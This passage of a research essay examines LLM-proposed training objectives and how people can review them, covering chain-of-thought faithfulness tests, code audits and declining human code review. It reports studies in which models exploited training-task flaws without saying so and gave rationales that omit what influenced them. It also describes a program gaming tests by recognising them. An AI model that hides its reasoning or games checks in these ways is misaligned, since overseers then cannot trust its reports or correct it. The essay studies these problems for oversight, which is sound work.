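Suppose there are 64 training problems. I is at most log 100, or 4.6, for a choice among 100 principles, and at most 9.2 for a choice among 10,000 programs. The square roots are then 0.19 and 0.27, so the principle-first search has the better guarantee if δ is below about 0.08. These are upper limits, and either search may do much better.

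For preference losses, δ could be large, because an error as small as GPT-4's missing minus sign can reverse a loss's effect. If δ is large, the code-first search would have the better guarantee.

An experiment on preference losses could separate some of these explanations by comparing four versions of the same search:

- GPT-4 writes a thought before each loss and sees all its earlier thoughts.
- It writes a thought each time, but the loop deletes the thought from later prompts.
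- It writes only code.
- It writes a thought each time, but the earlier thoughts in its context come from a different search.

The last version tests whether the content of the thoughts matters or whether any text of that length would work as well. Ten searches of each version would take about 16,000 A100-hours if training used as much compute as it did for DiscoPOP, so it is more realistic to start with the image classification task.

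### How researchers measure faithfulness

Most research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. The usual test plants a reason in the prompt and checks whether the model admits to using it. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version:

1. Ask an open-ended question that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask it again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
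3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer.
4. Count the share of these in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

If the hint changes 200 answers and the model acknowledges it in 30 of those cases, the score is 15%. Cases where the answer stayed the same don't count, because there was no influence to report. Open-ended questions make the model unlikely to guess the suggested answer. A second language model judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

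In 2025, Yanda Chen and others tested whether models disclose their use of six kinds of hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts that models did so in fewer than 20% of cases. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct results raised the rate at first, but it soon plateaued. Models also exploited flaws in their training tasks without mentioning this in their reasoning.

Models can give unfaithful reasoning even without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models answering ordinary questions had systematic biases that their reasoning did not mention. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not completely. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that also found reasoning models substantially more faithful than others, though that comparison used only one kind of hint, an opinion for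 the model to agree with.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) criticizes the hint test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against searching for the hint's words, since a model can mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning. Its experiments used small open models, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tests whether an explanation is informative. A second model predicts how the first will answer slightly altered questions, once with the first model's explanation and once without it. If the explanation raises the accuracy of the predictions from 50% to 60%, its "simulatability gain" is 10 percentage points. The paper concludes that models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. This is compatible with low disclosure rates, because an explanation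 can omit one influence and still describe others correctly.

### What carries over to proposed losses

Researchers measured the disclosure rate of below 20% on questions with known answers, using hints they chose because models might not mention them. The rate therefore doesn't show that four out of five rationales for new losses are unfaithful. It is still unknown how often a rationale for a loss omits something that influenced the proposal.

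Rationales for proposed losses may be more faithful than explanations of multiple-choice answers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and designing a loss is harder than picking an answer from a list. The DiscoPOP prompt also puts the "thought" entry before the code, so GPT-4 could use the thought when writing the code. Smith found that agents with a looser prompt tended to write the hypothesis after the code, when the written hypothesis could no longer affect that code.

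Even if GPT-4 writes the thought first, the code may not depend on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer, one through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. GPT-4 might recall a familiar loss from its training data as soon as it reads the prompt, then write a thought that fits that loss, in which case changing the thought wouldn't change the code.

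*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) offers one test of this. The model makes the smallest edit to its explanation that would support another answer, then answers again in a new session with the edited explanation. The explanation passes if the model switches to that other answer. For PADLL, the edit would change "less weight" to "more weight" for pairs with a negative ρ, and the slope of the new loss would show whether the code had changed to match.

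Passing this test would show that GPT-4 can follow a written idea, but not where the idea came from. GPT-4 might have produced the loss as a variation on its previous one, which also used weights, and added the point about outliers to justify it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a more general criticism by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally.

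A hint test would examine the step from prompt to thought. The experimenter could add a remark to the prompt that a well-known researcher favours exponential losses, then see whether GPT-4 proposes more of them and whether its thoughts mention the remark. Proposals vary between runs, so the test needs a baseline. If 10% of proposals are exponential without the remark and 40% are with it, the remark accounts for about three-quarters of the exponential proposals, and a faithful model would mention it in about 75% of those proposals. A more natural hint would be a changed score in the record, such as 7.981 instead of 7.881 for the hinge loss, because GPT-4 is supposed to use the scores.

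These tests need no training runs, since they compare proposals and not trained models. Hundreds of proposals would cost far less than one search.

### A false rationale as a hypothesis

GPT-4's reasons for writing a loss may not matter to someone who wants to know whether the loss works. The label-noise experiment for PADLL would be just as informative if GPT-4 had picked the weights at random and made up the reason afterwards. The experiment needs a specific claim that could turn out to be false, and GPT-4 supplied one that a person reading only the code might not have thought of.

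This is a good reason to keep rationales, but not to believe them. GPT-4 can write plausible reasons in seconds, even contradictory ones, while a proper test of one may take hundreds of A100-hours. Someone with limited compute should therefore first discard the rationales that the code contradicts, which removes many of them and takes almost no compute, and then choose which of the rest to test by how useful the answer would be.

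Whether a rationale gives the model's actual reasons matters to someone who wants to influence what the model proposes next. Suppose GPT-4 writes that it chose an exponential loss because the labels are noisy, but it actually chose one because a similar loss had just scored well. Giving it cleaner data and telling it about the change would then not affect its next proposal.

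## What readable code offers to oversight

The code of a proposed objective determines what the training run will compute, regardless of why the language model wrote it. Someone who has to approve the run can therefore learn a lot from reading it before using any compute. How much they learn depends on the form of the proposal and on whether anyone has time to read it.

### What a reviewer can establish before a run

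Applying the six-step procedure to a short preference loss shows in which direction and how strongly the loss pushes each pair, including at the extremes, and whether pairs affect one another.

The function's inputs also limit what it can do. In the DiscoPOP search, they are four log-probabilities per pair and β. The function doesn't receive the text of the prompt or the answers, so it can't single out medical questions, for example, unless their log-probabilities happen to be unusual. It doesn't receive the benchmark questions either. Python code can fetch data that wasn't passed to it, so the reviewer should also check that the function opens no files and reads only β from the training object. This check takes a minute for ten lines of code.

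Some searches forbid certain methods as well as certain inputs, and only the code shows whether the language model complied. The prompt in the search by Sygkounas and colleagues ruled out cross-entropy methods, but the best algorithm from that search uses one for planning.

A program can do part of this work without a reader. The DiscoPOP loop could have computed each loss's slope at ρ = 0, using some pairs that the model ranks correctly and some that it ranks wrongly, and flagged any slope that was zero or positive. Among the scored proposals in the run log, this check would have flagged four of the six wrong implementations (the adaptive margin, annealed, label-smoothing and certainty-scaled losses) and none of the other ten proposals. Each check would have taken less than a second, compared with 4 A100-hours for a training run. But it would also have flagged LRML, which did well even though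 its slope at ρ = 0 initially pushes training in the wrong direction. A person should therefore review flagged proposals before any are rejected.

### What no reading of the loss can show

If someone swaps the two answers in every training pair, DPO's code stays the same but the model learns the opposite preferences. Subtler patterns in the data also change what the model learns. DPO's loss has no term for length, but if raters chose the longer of two otherwise similar answers 70% of the time, the model learns to write longer answers. Training raises ρ to about 16.9, as it does with 30% wrong labels, here in favour of the longer answer.

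In reinforcement learning, the reward matters as much as the update rule. Suppose GRPO trains a model to write programs, and one of eight attempts passes the tests only by recognising them and printing the expected output. If the other seven fail, that attempt gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a genuine solution would get. The formula is easy to read, but reading it doesn't reveal the fault, which is in the tests.

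Reviewers also can't tell from the code alone how scale will affect a method. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project in which agents running on Claude, the company's language model, looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had recovered about 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, but their result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A method's code can be identical at both scales, so a reviewer would have had to test the method on a production-scale model to discover the problem.

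It is even harder to tell from the code what values a trained model will end up with. DPO's loss depends on the model only through ρ on the training pairs, and the DiscoPOP search had about 7,000 of these. Two models with the same ρ on every pair have the same loss, even if one lies about a subject that the pairs never cover. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes a 2025 article by Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, which says that the behaviour of such systems is "an emergent property" that nobody can yet read from the code and the trained weights.

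### A short loss, a five-part program and a neural network

The programs from the RLDiscover search take much more work to review than a ten-line loss. Each contains five functions, which prepare the observations, compute the critic's target, define the critic's loss, define the loss for the agent's choice of actions, and adjust the reward to encourage exploration. All five receive the current training step and share a store of values that persists between calls, so an update can depend on what happened earlier in the run.

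| | Ten-line loss | Five-part program | Neural-network rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | LRML | An RLDiscover champion | DiscoRL |
| What an update can depend on | The current batch and β | Also the training step and stored values | Whatever experience enters the network |
| How to find the slope | By hand | By running the code with realistic stored values | By probing the network |
| How to find inert parts | A linter and a few test values | Also the training program, to see which branches run | Experiments on the inputs and outputs |

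Functions that are clear on their own can have a joint effect that is easy to miss. The champion for Cheetah-run, a simulated running task, multiplies the reward by five in its exploration function, and its critic function uses a Huber loss with a threshold of 1. The larger rewards make the critic's errors about five times as large, so the loss stops being quadratic at an error of only 0.2 in the task's own units. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, where a language model rewrote all seven parts of a route-planning method. Parts that did well in separate tests did not always make the best complete algorithm.

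The exploration function deserves the closest reading, because it changes what the agent earns rewards for. All five champions for robot-arm tasks add rewards for partial progress, and the door-opening champion also rewards the arm for grasping and moving the object. A driving champion adds a term for the safety margin around the car and a penalty for standing still. These terms may be sensible, and they can't directly inflate the reported results, because Li and colleagues test the agents on the original reward. But someone who read only the critic's loss would not know that the agent's training reward differed from the one in the task description.

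A reviewer also needs the surrounding training program to tell which code actually runs. All 17 SAC champions contain a branch for PPO that never runs under SAC. The LunarLander champion has code to adjust its discount factor early in training, in a branch that its training program never reaches.

Reviewers can examine a neural-network rule such as DiscoRL's only by testing it on chosen inputs, and this gets harder the more inputs the rule has. The objective that Lu, Kuba and colleagues plotted has two basic inputs, so a grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 points. An equally fine grid for ten inputs would have 10²⁰ points, so a reviewer could test only a sample of them and might miss a region where the rule behaves badly.

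### How evolved code grows

Readable code can become harder to read during a search. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed programs that language models had written for general numerical optimisation, bin packing and route planning. It measured each program's length and structure, including how deeply its parts were nested. The programs tended to grow with repeated prompting, especially when GPT-4o kept modifying a single program.

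More complex programs scored better on numerical optimisation and bin packing but worse on route planning. The positive correlations don't show that complexity helps, because later programs are longer and have also gone through more selection. In route planning, one of the two systems found a near-optimal program within its first 20 attempts, and none of its later programs improved on it. In the other system, the code kept growing, but none of its features correlated strongly with the score. The extra code in these searches gave reviewers more to read and brought little or no benefit.

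Some of this growth is easy to reverse. An automatic clean-up like the one that shortened Lion would remove the unused quantile from DBAQL, but not the nearly inert one from AQL. Measures of code size can't detect such problems either. Van Stein and colleagues point out that a well-tuned algorithm and a badly tuned one can have identical structural features. For example, changing a margin from 0.1 to 20 doesn't affect these measures.

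A search could also be stricter than RLDiscover, which keeps a new component as long as the score doesn't fall. Keeping the old component unless the score clearly rises would leave less to review, but it might discard changes that help only in combination.

### RLDiscover's audit

Li and colleagues report reading all their champion programs and checking them for three kinds of misbehaviour: reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task), violations of the evaluation protocol, and changes to settings outside the five functions. These are good checks for an overseer to make. The paper refers to an appendix for the criteria and outcomes, but that appendix describes mechanisms such as robust losses and blended critics. It doesn't define what would have counted as reward hacking or give the number of programs that failed.

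The paper describes only mechanical checks. Li and colleagues reloaded each champion, confirmed that all five functions were present, compared the structure of its code with that of the starting program, and confirmed that its score was reproducible. The comparison guards against a silent fallback, in which the new code fails to load and the old code runs in its place. None of these steps would expose reward hacking, since a program that exploits a flaw in the task would load and reproduce its score like any other.

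Li and colleagues found the dead branches and the reversed entropy term by reading the code. The most useful product of that reading is a set of tables with 130 entries, one for each function in the 26 champions. The tables let outsiders notice things that the audit doesn't discuss, such as the added rewards for robot arms. A proper list of outcomes would also show, for each champion, which of these findings Li and colleagues considered acceptable and why.

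The audit covered only the winning programs. A typical search trained agents with about 230 candidate programs, and Li and colleagues don't mention reading the others. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 38 hours per search. Leaving the others unread is reasonable for simulated robots. It would be riskier if each candidate trained a capable language model with access to real systems, because harm could occur before anyone selected a winner.

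### Who has time to read the code

Some of the best measurements of how review changes when AI writes most of the code come from ordinary software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of proposed code changes had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times.

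| Share of code changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Even among the changes that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44% to 31%.

Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He et al. caution that this measure misses many defects. It is especially weak for training objectives, because developers undo a change when they notice a problem, and a loss with a misplaced β can still train a working model.

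Bodkin and colleagues found a similar trend in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate for changes with no detectable AI use, and to 36% for changes with it. Regular contributors meanwhile submitted a median of 183% more code. These figures suggest that people write roughly as many comments as before but spread them over almost three times as much code. Some of the missing comments may have been about small mistakes that automated tools now catch.

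At the leading laboratories, AI's share of the work is larger still. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep pace with Claude.

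OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that AI agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in mid-August. People still set priorities and judge results, and they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues note that an intervention doesn't show that anyone understood the code, because a researcher can respond to a failed run without reading the code. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

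These figures cover research and engineering in general, not training objectives. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, assessed Anthropic's use of AI in research in October 2026. According to Globaia's summary, AI mostly helps human researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. People therefore probably still make the main decisions about how the largest models learn, but this doesn't show how closely they read the code that implements them.

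*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. For a loss function, this may only replace one fluent explanation with another. It is safer to ask the AI for a short script that prints the slope at five values of ρ, because the reviewer can check the numbers by hand.

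### Real advantage or false assurance

Yu and colleagues mention in passing that human-readable programs make safety auditing easier. The DiscoPOP losses support this. An outsider with a calculator can read ten lines of code and find a missing β, a quantile that has no effect, or a slope with the wrong sign, without access to the trained model or the chips. Nobody could do this with the weights of a neural-network rule.

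Developers may have a reason to give up readable rules if unreadable ones start to perform better. But Lu, Kuba and colleagues replaced their learned network with a short formula that did just as well, and other developers could try the same before they adopt a rule that nobody can read.

The opposing view is that readable code reassures people who haven't read it. Bodkin and colleagues write that approval without comprehension "is meaningless". The printed formulas for LRML went through peer review at a major conference, yet they contain errors that a single test value would expose. Even a careful review of the loss does not cover the data or the reward, where the greater danger may lie, so an approved objective could make a training run look safer than it is.

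Rationales could add to the false assurance by telling reviewers what to see. Shen and Tamkin (2026), whose experiments Bodkin and colleagues cite, found that developers who used AI while learning a new programming library became less able to read and debug code. That is a finding about skills, and it leaves open whether a plausible explanation hides a particular fault. GPT-4's label-smoothing loss would be good material for a direct test:

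- One group of reviewers sees only the code.
- Another group sees the code and the rationale together.
- The last group receives the rationale only after writing down the slope at ρ = 0.

The experimenter then counts how many reviewers in each group notice that the loss favours the rejected answer. If 60% notice when shown only the code and 40% when also shown the rationale, about 95 reviewers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The last group would show whether working out the slope first protects reviewers from a misleading rationale.

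Much of the disagreement is about whether reviewers actually do the work, which Bodkin and colleagues propose to test directly. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors ask the researchers responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. If the researchers fail, the laboratory pauses any release that depends on the research until they have fixed the problem. They must understand the design and the code thoroughly, but they don't have to explain the root causes of the trained model's behaviour. This division is sensible for training objectives because it requires researchers to know what a person can learn from the code.

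A team that believed GPT-4's broken code performed label smoothing should fail such an audit. A team that mistook PADLL's lead of 0.053 for a proven gain might pass, because the grading rules separate errors of scientific judgement from failures of understanding. Sampling also limits what the audits can find. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one, but if only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The proposal still needs a trial at a leading laboratory.

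On this evidence, readability seems worth preserving because it lets people check an objective independently and with little effort. It should count in favour of a particular objective only when someone has done those checks and recorded the results.

### A review record

A useful record has six entries. Here it is for PADLL at β = 0.05:

| Entry | PADLL |
|---|---|
| Function and slope | DPO's loss times 0.9 if ρ ≥ 0 and times 0.45 if ρ < 0. The slope is −0.0225 at ρ = 0 and −0.011 just below it. Other pairs have no effect, and β keeps its usual role. |
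| Mismatches | Nothing decays. The discount applies to every negative ρ, not just to heavy mismatches. |
| Noise | One run, 0.053 above DPO. A single run's standard deviation is roughly 0.08. |
| Ablation | One comparison with DPO, which removes the discount. No runs with random half-weights or a smaller β. |
| Held-out behaviour | 14.1% wins on AlpacaEval, against 11.2% and 12.0% for two DPO models. About equal to DPO on summaries. |
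| Open doubts | Does the discount filter out wrong labels or only loosen the hold on the reference model? Does it reinforce mistakes that the model already makes? |

The reviewer should complete the first entry before reading the rationale and the second immediately after. Neither needs a training run, and a serious problem in either can make the remaining entries unnecessary. The noise entry should give the number of runs and the baseline. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to assess held-out behaviour. If the objective will train a model that people rely on, the reviewer should also look for changes that the search did not measure, such as longer answers or more frequent false statements.

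The reviewer should pair each open doubt with an observation that would settle it. For the first doubt about PADLL, that means adding an arm for DPO at a smaller β to the label-noise experiment. For the second, the reviewer could take questions on which the starting model prefers the wrong answer and compare how many PADLL and DPO each correct. Until someone has run both tests, the record justifies testing PADLL further but not replacing DPO with it.

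The record also has to include the exact code and the conditions of the run: β, the optimiser, the data and the number of pairs on each chip. A change to any of these can make an entry out of date. For example, DBAQL would need a new first entry if someone trained with 64 pairs per chip instead of two, even if its code had not changed.
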